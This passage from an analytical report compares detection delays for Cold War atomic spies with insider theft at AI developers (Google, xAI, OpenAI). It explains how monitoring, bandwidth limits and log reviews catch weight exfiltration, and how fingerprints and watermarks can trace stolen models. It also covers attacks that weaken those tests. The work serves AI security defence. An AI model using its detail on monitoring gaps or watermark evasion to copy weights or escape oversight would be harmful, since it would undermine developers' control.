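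Seborer's employers went further, and in August 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy sonar laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board overturned the decision, and he moved to another Navy post, where a colleague reported him again. He was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and he resigned in June 1951. The reviews found that he had communist associates but no sign of espionage. They probably helped end his access to secrets, but they came years after he had left Los Alamos and did not reveal what he had done there.

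### Why the average is misleading

These cases can't give a reliable average lag, because the table includes only spies who were discovered and so leaves out the cases with the longest lags.

The average time from a spy's first betrayal to public knowledge of it rose as more spies were exposed. In 1953 the public knew about four of the eight spies: Nunn May, Fuchs, Greenglass and Rosenberg. Their average was about 6 years. Hall's exposure in 1995 raised it to 15 years, Norwood's to more than 21, Koval's to 27 and Seborer's to 33. The average rose because each newly exposed spy had stayed hidden for much longer than the first four. If another twelve atomic spies from the 1940s are still unknown, they outnumber the eight known ones, and the typical spy has stayed hidden from the public for more than 80 years.

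Some atomic spies have certainly not been identified. According to NSA's history, several codenames linked to atomic espionage are still unidentified, and most of the unidentified codenames in the KGB's New York messages appear three times or fewer. Matching clues exposed Fuchs, but this method works poorly for an agent whom the KGB seldom mentioned. Other spies do not appear in the decoded cables at all. For example, the codebreakers did not read the KGB message about Seborer's group. The Independent reported an estimate of 300 Soviet spies in Britain and America whom nobody had publicly identified, but that is a rough press figure and covers all kinds of secrets.

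Engelbert Broda was an Austrian chemist who worked on the British atomic project in Cambridge. In 1953 MI5 felt sure that he had spied during the war but had no proof. He had returned to Vienna in 1947 and had a distinguished career there. According to a London Review of Books review of his son's memoir, he passed on atomic information between 1942 and 1945. The average time that atomic spies stayed hidden depends on whether the list includes people like Broda, whom investigators suspected but never caught.

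The delays before the authorities knew are less extreme, at about 3 to 10 years for the cases with reasonably firm dates. But these figures have the same bias, and they also leave out any spy whom an agency has identified but not disclosed. The FBI kept what it knew about Seborer secret for more than half a century.

### American spies since 1947

The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has a larger set of cases. Its database covers Americans who spied or tried to from 1947 onward, plus one case from 1942. PERSEREC keeps wartime cases in a separate database, so the atomic spies do not affect the figures.

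Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*–2015, analysed 209 people. The authorities intercepted 54 of them before they could pass anything on. The other 155 divide as follows:

| Began spying | Passed information | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 62 | 14 | 23 | 25 (40%) |
| 1980–1989 | 45 | 10 | 16 | 19 (42%) |
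| 1990–2015 | 48 | 14 | 22 | 12 (25%) |

Spies who passed something on, the only people counted in the table's percentages, were as likely to last five years in the 1980s as before. If those who were intercepted first are included, long careers fell from 37 per cent of the total in the first period to 26 per cent and then 18 per cent, a trend Herbig calls heartening. The first of these falls reflects the many more beginners the authorities stopped in the 1980s, often young servicemen who wanted money.

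The later fall may be partly real, but it looks larger in the data than it was. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who began in the 1990s and was still undetected would not be in the database. Herbig mentions that some earlier spies became known only after PERSEREC's previous report in 2008.

PERSEREC also measures how long people spied, which is usually shorter than the detection lag. Greenglass, for example, left Los Alamos soon after the war, but the FBI did not find him until 1950. The database would list his spying there as lasting a year or two, although the detection lag was about five and a half years.

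Even by this shorter measure, long-running spies were common. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, sold the Soviet Union secrets for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985. Fuchs spied for almost eight years, which would have put him among the 40 per cent of successful spies from the early Cold War who lasted at least five.

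## How soon would an AI developer notice that an insider had copied its weights?

Google took 587 days to discover that one of its engineers had been copying confidential files. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, says it took 17 days to discover a similar theft. Google's engineer took documents, and a judge described the xAI material as source code, so neither case is a theft of weights. Weights should be easier to guard, because the file is large and few people need to read it. But these advantages help only if the developer records what happens to the file and somebody looks at the records.

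### What could reveal a copy

A developer has four main ways of noticing a copy:

- Access logs record which account opened a file, when, and from which machine.
- Limits on outgoing data slow or stop a large transfer, and alarms alert security staff to it.
- If the company requires a second person's approval, nobody can read the weights alone, and every request goes on record.
- When someone resigns, security staff can review what that person copied in the preceding months.

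Limits and approvals can prevent a theft. Logs and departure reviews usually reveal a theft only after it has happened, but they have the most effect on how long it stays hidden, because an investigator who gets a tip has little to examine without logs.

In 2024 RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and set up programmes to look for insider threats. It thought they could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but found that the leading developers had not yet fully done so.

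Most staff don't need the weights file. Someone testing a model has to send it questions and read the answers, and the developer can provide an interface for this that doesn't expose the weights. This is one reason RAND considered weights easier to protect than a model's architecture, which more people need to know and an engineer can memorize.

Restricting access also makes alarms more useful. Suppose engineers legitimately move a company's weights 1,000 times a year, and a theft happens once in ten years. An alarm on every movement would produce 10,000 false alarms for each real one, and staff would soon stop paying attention. If the company can match 99.9 per cent of the legitimate movements to an approved request and raises an alarm only for the rest, there are about ten false alarms for each theft, few enough for security staff to investigate them all.

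Finding the thief is easier too. If only ten people can read the weights, investigators have only ten suspects. The codebreakers who looked for Fuchs started with a codename and had to work out what kind of person it belonged to.

### The size of the file

Take a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so this is a round figure. The file is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs 16,000 seconds to move it, or about 4.4 hours. In general, copying *P* parameters of *b* bytes each at *r* bits per second takes

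*t* = 8*Pb* / *r* seconds.

The table compares the weights with 1,000 documents of two megabytes each.

| Speed of the connection | Two terabytes of weights | Two gigabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 1.6 seconds |

An office worker can send a gigabyte or two out of the company's network in a day of video calls and file sharing, so the documents would barely change that day's total. Two terabytes would stand out even in a monthly total.

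The developer can stop the theft only while the weights are still being copied. If an alarm goes off at midnight and an analyst first sees it at nine in the morning, a thief copying at one gigabit per second has already finished. If the developer limits the connection to 100 megabits per second, the thief has copied only about a fifth of the file by then. That fifth is worth much less than a fifth of the full model's value, because a model's calculation runs through all of its layers and the thief would lack most of them. RAND included physical limits on bandwidth among the more advanced measures that developers should start on soon.

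Inside a data centre the same file is much less conspicuous, because developers routinely copy whole models between servers so that more customers can use them. An alarm based on size therefore works best where data leaves the company's control.

### How often somebody looks

If no alarm goes off, the lag depends on how often staff review the logs and how good they are at it. Suppose they do so every *R* days, and that each review has a probability *q* of spotting a particular copy. On average the first review comes *R*/2 days after the copy, and it takes another 1/*q* − 1 reviews to find it. The average lag is therefore

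*R*(1/*q* − 1/2) days.

With weekly reviews, a developer would take about four days on average to notice a copy if each review catches nine copies in ten, and about 67 days if each catches one in ten.

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the copy, which is too optimistic. Reviewers who miss a copy the first time will probably miss it the next time for the same reason. The theft can then stay hidden until something outside the logs gives them a reason to search for it.

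### Linwei Ding's uploads

Google discovered Ding's theft because of a presentation in Beijing. Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs, the processors most companies use for AI, run efficiently in its data centres. His job gave him permission to read the files he later took.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google was logging certain data transfers out of its network at the time, including transfers to online storage services. It also collected badge scans, login addresses and authentication records in a database, which automated tools and human analysts regularly checked for suspicious activity.

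| Date | Event | Days since first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal account | 0 |
| 2 May 2023 | Last upload in this series | 346 |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own company to investors in Beijing | 552 |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to another personal account | 560 |
| 8 December 2023 | After Google detects this upload, he signs a statement that he has deleted everything | 566 |
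| 26 December 2023 | He resigns | 584 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the presentation, searches its logs and finds the earlier uploads | 587 |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him | 654 |

Google noticed the December upload within six days. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving Google. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his connections with two Chinese companies. One had offered to make him chief technology officer within weeks of his first upload, and he had founded the other.

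Google apparently accepted Ding's explanation, since it did not find his earlier uploads until three weeks later. A full search on 8 December would have shortened the lag only from 587 days to 566. But in those three weeks Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned. Google found the uploads nine days before the flight, and the FBI carried out a search warrant the day before it.

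Most of the delay came before December. The uploads went on for almost a year, and almost eight more months passed before anyone searched for them. According to the indictment, the way Ding moved the files helped him avoid immediate detection. Google also had false badge records, which placed him at work in the United States on days when he was in China. Investigators discovered this when they checked video from the entrance to his building.

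Ding took documents rather than weights. They described the design of Google's AI chips, the GPU systems in its data centres, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. A document he sent to colleagues at his company described Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Doing so would have taken a lot of hardware and engineering, so his material was closer to Fuchs's reports than to a model that a thief could run immediately. The documents were also much harder to spot on the network than two terabytes of weights. The 587 days therefore show how long an insider's theft can go unnoticed at a large company with extensive monitoring, but they are a poor estimate of how long a theft of weights would stay hidden.

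### Searching old records

The search of Google's logs and Venona were both retrospective discoveries, in which investigators found old thefts by re-examining records from the time. Google had held the evidence for 19 months, and the United States for years, before anyone understood its significance.

The delays had different causes. Searching the cables could not have exposed Fuchs before late 1946, because the codebreakers held them but could not yet read them. Google could already read its own logs, which recorded a known employee's activity on its network, and it found the uploads on or about the day it first had a reason to look. More frequent searches could have exposed Ding much sooner.

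A company may delete its logs to save storage or protect privacy. If Google had kept only twelve months of logs, the search on 29 December 2023 would have missed the first seven months of uploads. If a thief had stopped copying more than a year before the search, those logs would have shown none of the theft. The US Army, by contrast, kept its cables for years without knowing whether anyone would ever read them.

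It can also take longer to find out how much was stolen than to discover the theft. The first indictment covered more than 500 stolen files, and by 2025 the count had risen to more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*. Stolen weights would be simpler to investigate in this respect. A model is one large object, so investigators should be able to tell from the logs whether all of it left, though not where the copy went afterwards.

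### A faster discovery at xAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped to develop Grok, on 28 August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled on 25 July. Three days later he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate that he had returned all company documents. xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from its security software, and wrote to him that day. It alleges that he admitted taking the files when he met its lawyers later that week.

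These are a plaintiff's claims, but they are informative about xAI's monitoring, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how long it took to notice a theft. The software was supposed to detect and prevent exfiltration, and it recorded the transfer, but xAI says nobody noticed for 17 days. The company says it relied on Li's certificate and let him leave without investigating further. If it had reviewed his recent activity on the day he resigned, it could have discovered the copying three days after it happened.

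Ding and Li both signed statements that they had kept nothing. Such a statement can help a company in court if it is false, but it doesn't show what the employee has copied. Both companies relied on these statements when their own logs could have shown that they were untrue.

xAI found out 17 days after the alleged copying, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI on 19 August and could have used the files there. xAI did not allege that he ever worked at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. If he had taken weights and a recipient had needed one week to get them running, the lag would have been 2.4 times the setup time, and the recipient could have used the model for ten days before xAI knew.

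On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. His lawyer objected that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

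xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had encouraged xAI's staff to steal secrets. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. She wrote that Li and another former employee had moved source code to their personal devices, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so, as Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so this was not a finding against Li. xAI tried again, and on 15 June Lin dismissed the revised complaint without allowing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI knew within three weeks who had copied its files, but ten months later it had not persuaded the court that it had a case against the company it suspected of wanting them.

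### The recording device at OpenAI

The lag was shorter still in the bugging case at OpenAI. The device that staff found on 30 September 2026 had been in the meeting room for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). This lag is for one device, and the criminal complaint mentions a second recorder, in a bag that the accused engineer allegedly left in another room. The true lag is longer if there were earlier recordings.

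OpenAI identified a suspect within days of the discovery. The meeting room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September. He had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him coming in and checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI also says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from.

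The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *The Wall Street Journal*. The charge does not concern weights, and OpenAI stated in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken any. The lack of any trace is strong evidence that he did not take weights if OpenAI records every attempt to read them, but much weaker evidence if its records have gaps.

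The alleged target was conversation about research and strategy, the same kind of secret as the insights Fuchs passed on. A developer could lose such secrets even if it guarded its weights perfectly. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that, after the arrest, researchers argued that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

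### Which insiders developers claim to stop

Anthropic does not claim that its current safeguards stop sophisticated insiders. On any reasonable reading, that group includes a skilled employee who has authorised access to the weights and help from a foreign intelligence service. Fuchs was a comparable insider in the 1940s.

Outside assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, though Anthropic disputes the basis of these assessments. A company just below that level may not reliably stop even ordinary insiders. The two higher levels are meant to protect against operations by capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and introduce.

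RAND based its 2024 report partly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and only two specialized in insider threats. The findings are therefore likely to be more reliable about how these companies protect their computers than about how a trusted colleague comes to steal from them.

Research on technical monitoring does not fill this gap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) present ways to check model servers for leaks, but these methods address compromised servers more than staff with direct access.

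The known cases also provide little evidence about sophisticated insiders. Ding was raising money for his own company and presented it to investors while he still worked at Google. Li, if xAI is right, copied files three days before he resigned to join a competitor. Both men had plans that were likely to attract their employer's attention. An insider who works for a state may have no new job and no company to promote. Fuchs went on working at Harwell for a year after his last contact with Soviet intelligence, and nothing he did there exposed him. The lags of 17 and 587 days may be too short to represent such insiders, just as the average lag from the early atomic spy cases was too short.

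The size of the file, however, makes earlier detection more likely, because even a very careful insider has to move something much larger than anything Ding took. A developer that keeps its weights on a few systems, requires a second person's approval and has staff on duty to answer alarms could reasonably hope to notice an ordinary insider's copy within hours. A developer that relies on routine log reviews would more likely take a few weeks. There is no good basis for estimating how long a sophisticated insider's theft would stay hidden. The developer might learn of it only from outside, for instance if a model resembling its own appeared elsewhere.

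## Can a suspect model be traced to stolen weights?

If a rival publishes the weights of a stolen model, the developer has a good chance of showing that the rival's model was derived from its own. If the rival only sells access, the developer can compare the two models' answers, which gives weaker evidence. If the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote, it needs to have put a hidden mark in the weights before the theft. None of these tests identifies the person who took the weights.

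A fingerprint is a trait already present in a model's weights or answers that can link a copy to its source. A watermark is a mark that the developer adds to recognise copies. Some tests need white-box access, which means inspecting the suspect model's weights, while others need only black-box access, which means seeing only its answers.

A suspect model will rarely be an exact copy of the stolen one. A rival would probably compress the stolen model or fine-tune it (train it a little further for its own purposes). A useful test has to identify altered copies without flagging similar models that other companies built independently.

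### Comparing the weights

Comparing two weight files number by number is unreliable because further training changes the numbers, and because very different numbers can carry out the same calculation, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) therefore compares products of weights, which stay the same when the factors change in this way.

They use the part of a language model called attention, which works out how much each word should influence the others. Two grids of numbers in each layer, the query matrix *Q* and the key matrix *K*, control this. The test has four steps:

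1. In each of the model's first eight layers, multiply the two matrices in two ways, *QK*ᵀ and *Q*ᵀ*K*, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.
2. Calculate the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second. Both describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in certain directions.
3. Scale each list so that its squares add up to one. The resulting 16 lists, with 4,096 numbers in all, are the model's fingerprint.
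4. Add up the absolute differences between the fingerprints of the two models. A total below 24 counts as a match.

The table gives some of the distances from Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023.

| Model | Relationship to Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fine-tuned for conversation | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Trained on another 500 billion tokens | 12.7 |
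| Llemma 7B | Trained on another 700 billion tokens | 12.7 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, before retraining | Cut to less than a fifth of its size | 23.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 34.5 |
| OPT 6.7B | Unrelated | 108.4 |

Even very heavy further training left the models well below the threshold, although the drastically cut-down version only just passed. On a larger benchmark of 65 models from seven families, the test was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on this benchmark, so the error rate on new models would probably be somewhat higher. The main failure was a model blended with a very small share of another model's weights.

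The three researchers also tried to defeat their own test by retraining Llama 2 7B specifically to change its fingerprint. Even when the model's command of language had badly deteriorated, its distance from the original was still below 17. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a related method and a model of about one billion parameters. These results are encouraging, but both teams attacked small models with methods they had thought of themselves. A rival with a large research staff might do better.

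A match in the weights is also more specific than a match in behaviour. SELF did not link a model to others when it had learned only from their outputs (distillation), so a match points to inherited weights.

The main difficulty is getting access to the suspect model's weights. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that an owner first compare the models' behaviour and, if this gives enough grounds for suspicion, seek the suspect's weights through legal channels. That may work against a company in the same country, but a foreign company with its government's support could refuse.

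### Comparing the answers

A teacher who suspects copying looks for shared mistakes, because two pupils can give the same right answer without copying. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

The developer starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public exam-style test for AI models. It asks its own model each question four times, rearranging the options so that each appears once under every letter. It keeps a question only if its model consistently and clearly prefers the same wrong option and an unrelated model seldom chooses that option. From these, it selects the 40 questions with the clearest and most unusual preferences. It then asks the suspect model these questions in all four orders and calculates the share of the 160 answers that match its own model's choices.

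The choice of questions greatly affects how well the test separates related models from unrelated ones. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers compared a fine-tuned version with a smaller Qwen model that they class as unrelated. On 40 random questions, the fine-tuned version agreed with the original 32 times, and the unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version agreed 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times.

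In the main experiment, the researchers compared 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Of these pairs, 98 were related, and the related models included fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the test detected 87.8 per cent of the related ones. In a second experiment, they varied how the suspect was set up, for example by giving it a role to play or documents to consult, and the test detected 93.5 per cent.

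Results like these may not carry over to other researchers' models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that another method of comparing answers had a high detection rate and almost no false alarms on about 700 altered models. When the Stemma team ran that method on its own benchmark, it did little better than chance. This seems to be partly because the team often used different prompt formats for the source and the suspect. The developer of a stolen model could face the same problem, because it does not control how the rival has set the model up. No competing team has yet tested Stemma in a comparable way.

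The results also do not cover deliberate disguise, because Zhang, Safronov and Martin assume that the rival has not adapted its model or service to evade the test. They acknowledge that a rival who expected these questions could weaken the test. Keeping the questions private would reduce this risk. The researchers also warn against basing an accusation on a score alone.

High agreement could also occur if a rival doesn't have the weights but its service secretly forwards customers' questions to the developer's service. The developer can check for this by searching its logs for the 40 questions.

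### Testing text alone

Sometimes a developer has only text to examine, such as articles that a rival's customers have published. The usual watermarks for AI-written text are little help after a theft, because the software that picks each word adds them, and a thief can run the stolen weights with different software.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark in the weights instead. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which many layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. It works as follows:

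1. The developer chooses a secret key, which selects a random quarter of the model's vocabulary (the "green" tokens) and three experts in the later layers.
2. It trains those three experts to make green tokens more likely, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.
3. To check a text, it runs the text through its own copy of the model. The choice of experts depends only on the text so far, so this reveals where the three experts would have influenced the next token.
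4. It counts the green tokens at those places and compares the count with what the unmarked model would have produced on average.

Let *H* be the number of green tokens found, and let *m* be the probability that the unmarked model gives to green tokens at a particular place. The score is

*Z* = (*H* − Σ*m*) / √(Σ*m*(1 − *m*)),

where the sums run over all the places that the three experts influenced. Suppose there are 100 such places and *m* is 25 per cent at each. Unmarked text would contain about 25 green tokens, give or take 4.3. A text with 40 scores about 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

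te Lintelo and colleagues did not rely on the formula to set the false-alarm rate. They scored four kinds of innocent text, including human writing and the output of a fine-tuned relative of the model, and set the threshold so that at most 1 per cent of each kind exceeded it. If they had used only the unmarked model's own text, the test would have flagged up to 4.7 per cent of human writing.

Across eight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters, the test detected 92.5 per cent of marked texts of 300 tokens, but only about half of those of 100 tokens. The watermark lowered the models' benchmark scores by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the share of texts detected for two of the models after various changes.

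| Change | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps of further training | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| New model trained on the marked model's text | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Text rewritten by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

The researchers also attacked the watermark directly, acting as a thief who knew the method but lacked the key. The attacks on the weights that kept most of the marked texts from being detected also reduced the model's accuracy more than ordinary further training did. Rewriting the text was more effective, but the thief would have to run a second model on every text before publishing it.

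An insider may have an advantage over the thief in these experiments. The watermark is secure only while the key and the unmarked version of the model stay secret, and someone trusted with the weights might be able to copy those too. The method also doesn't work on a model stolen before the developer marked it.

### How convincing is a match?

A developer that doesn't know who stole its weights may test every new model on the market. If it tests 200 unrelated models with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it should expect two false matches, and the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent. To keep that chance near 5 per cent, it needs a false-alarm rate of one in 4,000 per model, which is 5 per cent divided by 200.

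A single match is also weaker evidence when there are many suspects. Suppose that one stolen copy is on the market among 200 unrelated models, and the developer tests them all using Stemma with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. On average, the developer will find 0.88 true matches and two false ones, so only about 30 per cent of the matches will be right. If other evidence, such as a suspicious resignation, already makes it 50 per cent likely that one rival has the weights, a match with that rival's model raises the probability to about 99 per cent.

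Current benchmarks are too small to establish a false-match rate of one in 4,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher, researchers would need about 12,000 independent comparisons of unrelated models without a single false match. Stemma's main experiment had 672, and they were not independent because the same 56 models appeared repeatedly. A stricter threshold would also miss more real copies.

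Combining two different tests is more practical. If a comparison of answers and a comparison of weights each have a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and their errors are unrelated, one innocent model in 10,000 will be flagged by both. The developer can screen many models by comparing their answers, then seek the weights of the few that match.

These calculations assume an honest accuser. Zhang, Xu and Zheng showed that one older fingerprinting method is easy to rig, because its result depends on the text the tester feeds to the models. By searching for suitable text, they raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 per cent without altering either model. SELF uses no text, so it can't be rigged this way. For tests that need questions, a neutral party could require the accuser to commit to them before seeing any of the suspect model's answers.

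### What "provable" provenance guarantees

Some researchers offer mathematical guarantees instead of thresholds that worked well on a benchmark. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a suspect model and a list of candidates it might descend from. They give all the models the same prompts and measure how far each candidate's responses are from the suspect's.

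They then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. They shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times and check how often the shuffled data produce an equally extreme result. If this happens at most 5 per cent of the time, they move that candidate to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test with the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate passes.

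The method guarantees that, with enough prompts, the final list includes every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95 per cent of the time. A list that named every candidate would also meet this guarantee, so it does not limit the risk of accusing an innocent party, which matters more in a dispute than the risk of missing a source. Qiu and colleagues prove that the list will contain only true ancestors if there is a clear gap between how close they all are to the suspect and how close any unrelated model is. In a real dispute, nobody knows in advance whether such a gap exists.

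When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both 96 per cent of the time and listed 2.1 models on average. But the 455 models in the benchmark had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading developer's models have.

### Three public disputes

A Mistral model leaked in 2024 and circulated under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the leak, so confirming the model's origin did not require a fingerprint.

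In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* argued that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The weights in several parts of the two models had very similar statistical patterns, even though the models had different designs and split text into tokens differently, and Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. Two models from Alibaba's own Qwen family were much less similar to each other. Huawei denied basing Pangu on another company's model.

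Wang and colleagues later checked the claim with their own method. Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of it were the most similar to Pangu of the models they compared, while some others showed almost no similarity. They concluded that Pangu and Qwen might be related but that confirming this would take more evidence. This caution seems right because, although similar results from two methods make coincidence less likely, neither team had Huawei's training records.

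Such records settled the next dispute. On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyeon Ko, the head of another Korean AI startup, publicly accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar Open was part of a government-supported project (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026) that required companies to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko pointed to a 96.8 per cent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights.

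LayerNorm weights rescale the numbers that pass through a model, and they are a tiny part of it. In Llama 2 7B, weights of this kind make up less than 0.01 per cent of the parameters. Ko's figure was a cosine similarity, as VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports. This measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is a poor test for LayerNorm weights, because developers usually start them all at one and they tend to stay positive. If two unrelated lists have the same average, and the numbers in each vary around it with a standard deviation of *v* times the average, their cosine similarity is about

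1 / (1 + *v*²).

If *v* is 0.18, the similarity is already about 97 per cent, so two unrelated models could easily produce Ko's figure.

Upstage replied the next day at a public session in Seoul, where it presented training logs, experimental data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to KoreaTechDesk. It also said it had reused some open-source code for running the model, as the licence allowed, and had corrected the licence notice, Digital Today reported. South Korea's science ministry accepts that a company trained a model from scratch if the weights started out random and the complete logs and checkpoints can be verified, according to Newsspace (2026). Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification.

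An innocent developer can clear itself quickly if it has kept its training records and is willing to show them. A thief would have to forge a training history that leads from random numbers to the finished model, with checkpoints that fit together. A company's refusal to show its records is weaker evidence of guilt, because an innocent company may also refuse, to protect trade secrets.

Outsiders could compare the models in the Pangu and Solar Open disputes because both the suspect models and their alleged sources were public. Alibaba and Zhipu had published their weights for download, so even a proven match would have shown a false claim of originality, and perhaps a breach of licence, but not theft.

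### From a match to a thief

Zhang, Xu and Zheng list an open release, a commercial licence and a leak by an insider as ways someone might obtain a model before altering it. The fingerprint would be the same in each case. If the developer never released the weights, a match is much more incriminating, but the culprit could still be an employee, an outside hacker or someone at a company that hosted the model.

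A match may not show which model came first. SELF measures the same distance from model A to model B as from B to A, and two models can also resemble each other because both descend from a third. Dated checkpoints can usually resolve this, and they can also narrow down when the theft happened. If a rival's model released on 1 September most closely resembles a version the developer finished on 1 March, somebody probably copied the weights between those dates, and investigators can search the access logs for that period.

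Without such logs, the developer would have proof of a theft but no suspect, much like the American codebreakers in December 1946. Watermarks could help if the developer gave each copy of the weights a different one, since a match would point to the people who had access to that copy. But if ten engineers had all used the same copy, the match would not show which of them stole it.

A model's output about its own origin is much weaker evidence than any of these tests because, like its other output, it comes from patterns in the training data and from the model's instructions. Users who infer theft when a chatbot names another company as its maker may therefore be wrong. Many web pages contain conversations in which a well-known chatbot introduces itself, and a model trained from scratch on those pages may repeat the introduction. Distillation can have the same effect. A thief can also instruct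 a stolen model to give a different name.

Fingerprints can shorten the detection lag only after the rival releases something to test. In the example above, a test on the day of release would reveal the theft up to six months after it happened. If the rival needed one week to get the weights running, the lag could be about 26 times the time to use. If the rival used the model only inside its own company, the developer would have nothing to test.

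## If the rival keeps the model private, would its progress reveal the theft?

A rival's sudden progress might make a developer suspect theft, but would rarely prove it. Outsiders can't query a private model or inspect its weights, so they can only judge by what the rival achieves, and companies and countries improve quickly for many other reasons.

American officials have faced this question with nuclear weapons. In 1949 they detected the first Soviet atomic test within days, but the test did not lead them to a spy. In the 1990s they inferred from Chinese tests and a Chinese document that someone had given away secrets of a US warhead. They then spent years investigating a man but never charged him with giving those secrets away.

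### The Soviet test of 1949

On 3 September 1949 a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped dust from the air. Technicians checked the filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactivity. It was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), a collection of declassified documents on the test. Six days later the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) still listed volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, as possible causes.

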